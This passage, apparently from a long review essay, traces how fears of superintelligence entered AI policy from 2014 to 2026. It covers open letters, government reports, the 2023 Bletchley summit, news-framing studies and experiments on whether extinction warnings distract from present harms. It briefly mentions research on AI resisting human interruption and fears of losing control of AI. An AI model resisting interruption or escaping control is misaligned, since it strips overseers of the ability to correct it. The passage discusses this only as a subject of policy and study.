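O'Sullivan credits Bostrom with organising scattered fears into a rigorous framework, which then became required reading in Silicon Valley. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he called it "our biggest existential threat", and the physicist Stephen Hawking soon told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". BGR quoted both men when Bill Gates also voiced concern in early 2015. Gates expected machines to do many jobs for people at first, which could be positive, but to become a concern a few decades later. The Week's *Bill Gates* reported that he did not understand why some people were not concerned.

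None of the three was an AI researcher, which made them easy to dismiss. The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run charity, set out to recruit AI researchers. It held a private conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015 with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for it, according to CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*.

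An open letter followed, which had over 70 signatories on 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included all three founders of DeepMind, the AAAI's president and Horvitz, who had convened the sceptical panel. Four days later Musk gave $10 million for research grants, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and the total eventually passed 11,000.

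Bart Selman, the panel's other chair, explained the change of mood in a talk. In 2009 the panel had seen no great urgency, and warnings from outside the field had seemed alarmist. Five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because of progress in machine perception, which Selman described in *Intelligence Explosion* as "starting to work (finally!)". On this account, progress in the technology persuaded the experts, and Bostrom's book gave them a way to describe their worries.

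The letter's wording also helped superintelligence reach governments. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) referred to reaping AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls" and did not mention extinction, so a researcher who thought superintelligence absurd could still sign. The signatories asked for more research, a remedy governments already knew how to fund.

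### "Little impact on current policy"

In May 2016 President Barack Obama's science office announced workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and invited public comments. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces some of the replies. Bostrom named four "shovel ready" research topics, including how to keep a machine from resisting when people interrupt it. A Boeing employee thought human-level AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

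Most of the established bodies disagreed with Bostrom. The AAAI told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence and that false perceptions of a threat should not curtail research. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, said fears of rogue AI came from a misunderstanding of what AI is. A respondent from the Niskanen Center, a think tank, said doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

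That October, the White House concluded in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". Officials gave two reasons. They agreed with private-sector experts that human-level AI was at least decades away, though a footnote put the range of expert opinion at "2030 to centuries from now". They also argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same near-term policies whether or not the fears were justified. Those policies were to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities.

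The second argument has merit. If superintelligence was decades away, research on controlling existing machines was a sensible way to prepare for it. But the argument fails if preventing a disaster requires something no government would do for any other reason, such as limiting how powerful a model a company may train. It also needs revisiting whenever the forecast changes, and the officials did discuss how to recognise milestones on the way to human-level AI.

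MIRI called the report "very promising" because it acknowledged the risk and recommended research. But in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued that officials had underestimated AI and therefore made weak recommendations on transparency.

In an interview with *Wired* that the World Economic Forum (2016) quoted, Obama said most people were asking whether a machine would replace them at work, not worrying about the singularity. But he saw "some prudence" in watching for signs of general intelligence, in case a later generation had to deal with it.

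Over the next six years, Bostrom and others developed proposals that few ministers had asked for. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn identified aims that deserve more weight in long-term AI policy than in ordinary policy. Governments gave the subject only a sentence or two in official documents. Britain's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 stated that the government took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, but attached no institution or budget to that statement.

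### 2023, month by month

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by one estimate it had 100 million users two months later. In January and February 2023, public debate about it focused mostly on cheating in schools, false answers and jobs.

In March OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model. About a week later the Future of Life Institute published its second famous letter, which called on AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No major laboratory stopped. The letter warned about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (quoted in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI going rogue?*, 2026), and also raised propaganda and the loss of jobs.

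Governments were still focused on other issues. On 29 March Britain published a white paper on AI regulation that mentioned existential risk only as an example of an unlikely danger to monitor. Two days later Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about a month.

In April the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Ministers wanted the taskforce mainly to give Britain its own capability in these models and to encourage businesses and public services to adopt them safely.

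The turning point came in May, when Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google to speak freely about its dangers. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that government and industry could manage the risks together, and suggested licensing the most powerful models.

On 22 May Altman and two colleagues published *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They proposed that leading developers coordinate, perhaps by limiting how fast capabilities grow each year. They also proposed that an international agency, like the one for atomic energy, inspect the largest projects. They did not want licences or audits for models below a high threshold.

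Two days later Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The official account listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American charity, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the three company heads who had met Sunak all signed it.

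On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would hold a global summit on AI safety that autumn, and the government's press release referred to the experts' warning of the week before. Later that month the investor Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chairman. He had recently published an essay calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI".

In July seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. The same month Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at AI companies, published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which used "frontier AI" to mean the most capable and potentially dangerous models. In August Britain announced that it would hold the summit at Bletchley Park, and in September it renamed Hogarth's group the Frontier AI Taskforce.

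Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning word for word in her annual speech to the European Parliament on 13 September, as Bareis and colleagues note. She proposed an international panel to advise on AI, like the one for climate change, but she also promised European start-ups access to supercomputers.

On 26 October Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. He warned that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity might lose control of the kind of AI sometimes called "super intelligence". He added that nobody should lose sleep over this risk and that Britain would not rush to regulate. Four days later President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

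The summit took place on 1 and 2 November and produced a joint declaration. Britain launched its institute there and promised to continue the taskforce's funding for the rest of the decade if the need remained. In December the European Union agreed on its AI Act, which included extra duties for the most powerful general-purpose models.

### What opened the window?

ChatGPT's release, which came before all of this, explains why governments paid attention to AI better than it explains why they paid attention to the risk of extinction. Italy's regulator treated the chatbot as a privacy problem. British officials published a white paper four months after the release, when ChatGPT was already popular, and it contained almost nothing about catastrophe.

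The growth in capability accounts for more. The pause letter used GPT-4 as its threshold, and several prominent researchers said that recent progress had changed their minds. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) quotes Bengio telling an interviewer in 2023 that he had thought the danger "too far off into the future" until things "accelerated unexpectedly". Selman had described the same sequence in 2014. The effect of the new capabilities is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT's popularity, because OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 less than four months apart. But popularity alone would not have given Bengio a reason to revise his forecast.

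Expert signatures left the clearest trace in official documents. Von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement, and Britain cited it when announcing the summit. But the statement cannot have started Britain's change in position, because Downing Street had used the phrase "existential threats" six days before it was published. Signatures alone are not enough to change policy. Thousands of people signed the 2015 letter, yet the White House still gave superintelligence little weight in 2016. Many thousands also signed the pause letter, but no government adopted the pause it called for.

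Politicians could repeat the extinction statement of 2023 without promising anything because it contained no demand, unlike that year's pause letter, which contained a specific and burdensome one. This seems to count against the idea that the singularity failed to reach governments because it came without a remedy. But by June 2023, companies and researchers were offering tests, inspections and licences to go with the warning, and Sunak chose the tests.

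Philanthropic funding helps explain why those proposals were ready, but it began too early to explain why governments acted in 2023. Tallinn and Musk were already paying for conferences and research in 2015. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, was funding the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. By then Muehlhauser, who had sold the singularity brand, worked on the foundation's grants for AI governance.

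O'Sullivan gives this explanation great weight, arguing that the idea spread because "a well-resourced movement has given it money and access to power". He points out that some members of Britain's taskforce had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation, but he doesn't cite a decision that those members changed. Officials had written about uncontrolled AI in 2021 without acting on it, so sympathetic staff probably helped but were not enough.

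The timing of events in May 2023 closely fits an explanation based on company lobbying. OpenAI published its proposal on a Monday, and its chief executive was in Downing Street that Wednesday. But *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union the year before to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's high-risk category. It was therefore seeking lighter duties for existing products before it proposed an inspectorate for future ones. The documents support the view that lobbying influenced which rules governments chose. They are weaker evidence that companies created the fear of extinction, which Hinton and Bengio also expressed although they had no product to protect.

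Competition with China explains the least about the change. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT, citing mainly military concerns. Britain invited China to its summit over the objections of some of Sunak's own party, which suggests the government was not thinking only of a race. Rivalry may better explain why the pause failed, since its opponents argued that China would use the six months to catch up. Britain and the EU were also competing with each other and with Washington to lead on AI rules, which gave both a reason to act quickly.

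The evidence best supports the explanation that a more capable model changed some leading scientists' minds, and that their warning gave politicians a reason to act. Companies also had easy access to those politicians, and researchers who had worked on the subject for years had usable proposals. Sunak's own interest in technology probably mattered too, though that is hard to test.

Some regulation would have come without the warnings of extinction, since the European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Britain would also have spent its £100 million, which it announced before it took up the warnings, but the purpose of the spending changed. Within about six months, a taskforce that ministers had designed mainly to build and spread AI became an institute for finding out whether AI was dangerous. This is some of the best evidence that the superintelligence framing altered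 a policy, even though officials usually preferred the term "frontier AI".

### Whose interests does superintelligence serve?

In a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan argues that warnings of catastrophe mainly benefit the companies building AI. Their leaders use the warnings to present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, who need vast investment and little interference. Meanwhile, handheld devices direct warehouse workers' movements, and moderators in poor countries watch violent material all day so that AI systems can learn to filter it. He observes that Biden's order mentioned labour and civil rights but imposed its strongest duties on large future models.

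O'Sullivan's best example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been candid with it, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire them. Altman returned within days and most of the board left. O'Sullivan concludes that the company set aside its talk of protecting humanity once that talk threatened investors' interests. The episode does show that OpenAI's unusual structure could not restrain its chief executive, but someone worried about superintelligence would fear the same failure.

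The claim that fears of catastrophe crowded out attention to present harms is harder to support for 2023. The EU added its rules for powerful models to an act that already covered hiring, credit and policing. That year, New York City began enforcing a law that requires employers to audit automated hiring tools for bias. Officials have limited time, so some crowding out is likely, but O'Sullivan names no measure for workers that a government dropped because of concern about superintelligence.

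Garibay-Petersen and colleagues are more concerned with how the framing affects democracy. They read 31 English-language texts by prominent commentators on technology, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release. Thirteen were enthusiastic about AI, ten predicted catastrophe, five criticised both positions and three presented several views.

The study found that both enthusiasts and those who feared disaster said AI would affect "humanity" as a whole. This hides that some groups will lose more than others, and makes it harder for those groups to organise. Many writers also described AI as an agent developing on its own, which leaves people able only to react. Because everything was supposedly accelerating, there seemed to be little time to deliberate. The study adds that the critics called for immediate action too, but against different problems.

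The researchers acknowledge that they covered a visible but limited field. The texts they studied can show how public figures spoke, but not whether legislators deliberated less as a result. The researchers also support their case with doubts about AI's technical abilities that are becoming outdated. For example, they cite a 2024 study by Jones and Bergen to reject claims that GPT-4 had passed the Turing test, but another model passed it a year later. Their argument about who gets to decide would be stronger without these doubts, because it does not depend on AI being weak.

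Oldenburg and Papyshev agree that the framing narrows the choices. They find that MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute each describe a future that is nearly fixed unless people adopt their own remedy. MIRI's remedy is a global "off switch". Oldenburg and Papyshev think such certainty encourages crude rules, such as Biden's computing threshold, which treats larger models as more dangerous. They would prefer governments to monitor how systems behave in use and adjust the rules accordingly.

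Their evidence is one text per camp, and the MIRI text dates from 2025, so it cannot have influenced the decisions of 2023. They say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers. They also view the British institute, now the AI Security Institute, more favourably than their general argument would suggest. They describe its approach as pluralistic and based on evidence because it studies present harms as well as loss of control.

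In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) made the political criticism while taking superintelligence seriously. He objected that writers had treated the risk as a technical problem of giving machines the right goals. He imagined an economy with few limits on markets in which engineers had solved that problem. Firms compete to grow, so those that handed more decisions to machines, paid less in wages and passed less profit to their owners would displace the rest. The machines would do what the market rewarded, and most people, including the rich, might still be worse off. Pueyo assumed that governments would not intervene, but he identified a danger that testing individual models would miss.

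A common reply to O'Sullivan is that the warning is older than the companies. Good published his argument in 1965, and Bostrom's book came out before OpenAI existed. Industry has also been divided. The Chamber of Commerce rejected the fear in 2016, and in 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called it "preposterously ridiculous". Andreessen, who invests in AI, accuses large companies of using exaggerated risks to get a "government-protected cartel". He and O'Sullivan both suspect that the warnings serve those companies, but Andreessen wants less regulation and O'Sullivan wants more democratic control.

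Scepticism can also serve commercial interests. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), the risk researcher Seth Baum pointed out that AI companies could profit by playing down the danger to avoid regulation. Tobacco companies had done this by keeping the public unsure whether smoking was safe, without needing to prove that it was. The same tactic would be easier with superintelligence because the subject is so uncertain and has so many qualified sceptics.

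Baum was describing a possibility, and he thought most of the scepticism he saw in 2018 was honest. The AAAI, for instance, had an interest in protecting research funding when it told the White House that fears of superintelligence were exaggerated, but its members had good technical reasons for thinking so.

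## What the framings do to news coverage and public opinion

O'Sullivan complains that warnings of catastrophe serve AI companies, and Baum complains that doubt could serve them too. Both complaints depend on the public hearing these messages and reacting to them. Some researchers have measured what newspapers print, and others have shown people headlines and then asked what they think.

### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

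In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) collected every article *The New York Times* had published since January 1986, more than three million, and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated how optimistic each paragraph was about AI and marked which hopes or concerns from a list it expressed.

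Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. Coverage of AI fell to its lowest level in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009, as both optimistic and pessimistic articles increased. Although coverage remained mostly optimistic, the share of AI articles that raised the fear of people losing control of AI more than tripled after the 1980s, and worry about jobs also grew sharply.

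The loss-of-control trend is based on little data. The workers found only 231 mentions in thirty years, and a mention counted even if only one worker ticked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about one tick in five was wrong. They also found a similar rise in Reddit posts between 2010 and 2015, which makes the trend more believable.

Their list included the singularity twice, as a hope and as a concern, because some writers expected it to bring immortality and others expected it to replace or kill people. A simple count of the word would have combined the two.

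A newspaper story about the 2009 Asilomar panel, which Horvitz convened, shows how reporting can change a message. The panel's chairs reported overall scepticism about any large-scale loss of control, but the story described computer scientists "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI who were debating whether to limit research. The story was not false, since some panellists did want more work on safety, but it would have left readers more worried than most of the panel was.

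### Four frames in the American press

In *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used a keyword search instead of paid readers. They searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources, published between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then looked for terms that signal one of four frames. For instance, they counted an article as using the Competition frame if it mentioned AI within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race" or "Sputnik".

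| Frame | Some of the search terms | Uses, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year of highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | arms race, Sputnik, rivalry | 1,702 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World Without Work | mass joblessness, fourth industrial revolution | 688 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | golden opportunity, AI revolution | 670 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer Robots | autonomous weapons, existential risk | 480 | 0.2% | 2015 |

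The search found these frames in only 3,207 of the AI articles, or 2.6 percent. Many of the others were financial reporting or mentioned AI in passing. Imbrie and colleagues checked 250 articles by hand and found six that the search should have caught. If those 250 were typical, the search missed about 2,900 framed articles, nearly as many as it found. With so small a sample, the number missed could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 6,000.

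The search terms also split up the framings that matter most for AI policy. An article that mentioned the "fourth industrial revolution" counted towards World Without Work, even if its author was as hopeful as Schwab's supporters, while one that mentioned an "AI revolution" counted towards Economic Gold Rush. "Existential risk" counted towards Killer Robots, although superintelligence and drones that pick their own targets are different problems. Imbrie and colleagues connect that frame's peak in 2015 with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which was very active that year. But Musk and Hawking had begun warning about superintelligence the year before, and Musk was the person most often mentioned in Killer Robots articles, so the counts don't show whether the peak came from the campaign or from those warnings.

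PR Newswire, which distributes companies' announcements rather than journalism, supplied 28 percent of the AI articles and 380 of the 1,702 uses of the Competition frame. A company's claim to be ahead of its rivals is weak evidence of whether Americans see AI as a race with China. *The New York Times* used the Killer Robots frame more than any other source. The database did not include *The Wall Street Journal* or *The Washington Post*.

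A frame can reach more people even as its share of coverage falls. The World Without Work frame had its highest share in 2015, but 301 of its 688 uses came in 2020, because the press was publishing much more about AI by then. A regular reader may well have seen more stories about lost jobs in 2020 than in 2015.

### Gloomy about everything

American news about AI has become known for its warnings. To find out whether AI itself is the reason, Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, had two language models state the moral of 8,924 articles about AI. Twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East published the articles between January 2022 and September 2024. The morals of the North American articles leaned towards scepticism, risk, exploitation and greed, and focused less on development and cooperation.

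Piper and Pearman also examined 4,000 articles that came up in the same search but were not mainly about AI. They estimate that 33 percent of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent elsewhere. But 41 percent of the North American articles on other subjects were negative too. North American journalists were more negative than others about most subjects, and slightly less negative about AI than about the rest.

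North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral. The gap shrank to 5 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, but that adjustment may go too far, because a warning about AI is part of what makes an article negative. The comparison with other subjects is the stronger evidence.

Coverage elsewhere has been much more positive. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a study of three German newspapers in which 86 percent of 2,240 articles presented AI positively. Those articles date from 2016 to 2021, before ChatGPT, so they are not directly comparable to the North American ones. The review also cites a study of Chinese state-aligned media that found almost no mention of risk.

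### Looking for the three names

All these studies count themes or tone, and none compares how often writers used "superintelligence", "singularity" and "Fourth Industrial Revolution" from year to year. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which covers 12,385 articles from six countries, lists about forty search terms, including "driverless car" and "weapons system" but none of these three names. Articles about superintelligence would usually have been included anyway because they mention AI, but readers can't identify them from the totals.

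Parliamentary records are also hard to analyze. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* describes an attempt to chart how British members of Parliament spoke about AI between 2015 and 2022. The researchers had to make a long series of decisions about which speeches to include and which words to ignore, though the task had looked like a few lines of code. They could not tell beforehand which techniques would be useful.

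The word "superintelligence" has come up in individual debates at Westminster. On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record. Five days later Baroness Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence to arrive, and Lord Leong, a government whip, replied that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In an exchange that winter, published by Westminster Brief, a peer asked what superintelligent AI, as distinct from generative AI, would do to the labour market. That question applied the superintelligence framing to jobs, the main worry in the Fourth Industrial Revolution framing.

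Two questions in a week are a sign of organised interest more than public demand. Lord Hunt thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support.

Members of the US Congress seemed less engaged at about the same time. *What Washington says about AGI*, a blog post from January 2026, used one AI model to search for every member's public statements and another to score how seriously each member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Few members had said anything that took AGI seriously, and the search found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 of them. The post warns that politicians change their minds constantly and that much of the work was improvised, so the scores are a rough guide at best.

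### How people in the industry talk

Article counts cannot show what a phrase means to the people who use it. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) combined computer analysis with interviews. They collected 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They found 44 AI professionals through LinkedIn and conducted 57 interviews with them, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023.

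The computer analysis places words that people use in similar contexts close together in a mathematical space, then finds clusters. One cluster in the newspapers centred on "fourth industrial revolution". On Twitter, "singularity" appeared in a cluster about existential risk, with "take over", "destroy", "wipe out" and "utopia". Fast and Horvitz had found the same mixture of hope and dread in thirty years of *New York Times* coverage.

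Anthis and colleagues identified three debates in the texts and interviews, one of which is about method. Engineers can build AI from the top down, by writing rules, or from the bottom up, by letting a system learn from huge amounts of data. Supporters of the bottom-up approach expect rapid progress from ever larger systems, while critics associate it with bias and unpredictable behaviour. One data scientist complained that people no longer cared about experiments and just wanted to "predict, predict, predict".

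In the debate about mind, people disagree over whether AI is a tool or something more like a coworker. One software engineer called the coworker idea a marketing ploy, while another person described a chatbot as an early "proto-entity". A researcher at a leading laboratory thought that even very advanced systems probably had no overarching goal, and so resisted imagining them as people. Bostrom's argument depends on a machine that pursues goals, so people's views on this question affect how plausible they find the superintelligence warning.

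In the debate about morality, people disagree over whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Interviewees usually stressed either the benefits or the risks, seldom both. An Indian data scientist recalled that during the Industrial Revolution Britain bought cheap Indian cotton, processed it and sold it back, which ruined India's own textile industry. The scientist warned that the countries and companies that control AI could now do the same to the rest of the world.

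People's feelings about the speed of events changed most clearly between 2021 and 2023, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released chatbots. Some of the professionals already worried about keeping up in 2021, and more of them did in 2023. A manager in AI policy admitted to "a little bit of difficulty thinking beyond the weekend". Younger people tended to be more excited than anxious. But only 13 people gave interviews in both years, so part of the change may come from who agreed to talk.

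Anthis and colleagues also suggest how a warning could backfire. People repeating the message that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate AI strictly might leave out the call for regulation, so that investors hear only that superintelligence is coming. The example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the most persistent advocates of slowing AI down. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The interviews were not designed to measure such effects, and one chief executive's recollection proves little about investors in general.

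### The distraction argument

Critics of the extinction warnings worry that they may draw attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Editors have limited space, officials, researchers and charities have limited time and money, and extinction makes a more gripping story than a biased hiring program. Critics also argue that the warnings suit technology companies, which would rather discuss a hypothetical future machine than the products they sell now. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quotes the editorial's call to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee later called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

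This argument is reasonable, and people can accept it even if they think extinction is possible. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* considered stories about superintelligence important but feared that such vivid stories distracted people from more pressing issues. One of them said that a thought experiment from Bostrom's book is easy to talk about, but that this does not make it the greatest risk.

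*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. Each step of this claim could be wrong. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it could have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. Even if the talk did bring in money, that would not show that the money made people neglect bias or misinformation.

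### Testing distraction on readers

Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the argument directly. In Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they describe three online experiments with 10,800 people:

| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States |
| 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom |
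| 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States |

One group in each experiment read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

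The existential headlines did make people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. These effects are modest, given that people answered right after reading five alarming headlines.

The existential headlines mostly did not lower ratings of immediate harms, as they should have if they distracted people. In Study 1, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. The exception was Study 2, where the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. Study 3 was larger and found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests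 that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with Study 3.

In every group in Study 3, participants considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely. They expected both kinds of harm to matter about equally if they happened.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people forget about bias within the next few minutes, but they cannot show what years of such coverage do. The ratings are also a weak test of whether risks compete for attention, because a participant can give every risk a nine without having to choose between them.

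A reader can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, but a committee with one free afternoon may have to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions. Testing the claim about institutions would require different data, such as how many hearings, inspectors and research grants went to present harms before and after the extinction warnings of 2023.

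Some commentators have ignored this limit. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments and calls the distraction claim simply untrue. Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" distract from present ones.

### Which warning moves people?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure for AI regulation. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see nothing in the warnings about their own lives. They also argue that messages about job loss, damaged relationships or mental health raise concern more, and they tested such messages on 1,063 people.

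Several of these researchers work for organisations that run or advise campaigns, so they have a practical reason to find out what works, but they were also looking for a message to use. Raising concern is also only a first step. Someone worried about a job might want retraining or a tax on automation, neither of which would limit the most powerful models. A campaigner who wants such limits could win more supporters with the message about jobs but find that they want other policies.

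### Selling "Super Intelligence"

Trump renamed AI partly to improve its image. He complained that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026). Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, told reporters that the White House was worried a backlash against AI and data centres might hold back economic growth and help China. But he called it "wishful thinking" to expect much from a name that misdescribes the technology. He reasoned that if "artificial" already frightens people, "super" should frighten them more.

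Ronald Kline, a historian at Cornell University, noted that "super intelligence" implies going beyond human intelligence, whereas the researchers who adopted "artificial intelligence" in 1956 wanted to simulate it. Officials who use "super intelligence" when reassuring voters about a chatbot are therefore using the word Bostrom used for a technology that might kill those voters.

These are expert predictions rather than measurements. They fit what researchers know about framing, since wording matters most when a subject is unfamiliar. Many Americans already use AI, and a new name gives them no reason to stop worrying about jobs and data centres. Trust in the person renaming it may also matter. In a Quinnipiac University poll that eNCA reported in October 2026, 25 percent of voters were satisfied with Trump's approach to AI and 58 percent were dissatisfied.

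Trump held a vote on the social network Truth Social on what to call artificial intelligence, and "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence". The voters were mostly his own followers, and they could not choose to keep "artificial intelligence". A proper test of the name's effect would give randomly chosen people the same description of a system, call it "artificial intelligence" for half of them and "Super Intelligence" for the others, and compare how much each group trusted it and wanted it regulated.

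Companies may use the term "super intelligence" without believing in it. Meta and Musk have both adopted it, but an industry lobbyist in Washington expected most firms to use it when they talk to the administration because it "isn't a fight you need to pick". This will make news coverage of superintelligence harder to measure, since a surge in the word's use in 2027 may come largely from federal agencies and their suppliers describing ordinary software.

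## From preventing catastrophe to managing a changed society

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), endorsed by 87 countries, focuses instead on growth, skills and access to computing, and does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Between the two summits, writers and officials increasingly described AI as a change in work, power and institutions. They disagreed about how large the change would be and whether people would still be in charge afterwards.

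### How large a transformation?

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later funded AI fellows in Congress, wanted a term for powerful AI that did not depend on comparing machines with human minds. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, proposed "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky, who led the foundation, added a more detailed definition. AI would qualify if it met any one of these conditions:

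- it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that causes such a transition;
- it could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs or wages in 2016;
- it was itself the main cause of such a transition, for instance as a surveillance system or a weapon.

A machine that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might meet the first condition while being useless at most other things. AI can be transformative without being superintelligent, though a superintelligence would very probably count as transformative.

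In 2016, Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036. He based the estimate largely on undocumented conversations, many of them with three researchers who were also close friends, including Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic. Karnofsky admitted that the three were not a representative sample.

In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) reported that most people who read the definition of transformative AI misunderstood it, partly because they had heard so much about a Fourth Industrial Revolution, a similar-sounding idea that usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the difference, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history. The change that followed the first Industrial Revolution was far larger than any due to the Black Death, the world wars, or the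 supposed second and third industrial revolutions, so a fourth revolution the size of the third would not count as transformative.

Governments adopted the word "transformative" without Karnofsky's definition. His term covered changes that might turn out very well or very badly, but the Bletchley declaration uses the word as praise, referring to AI's "transformative opportunities" and "transformative positive potential".

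### Normal technology

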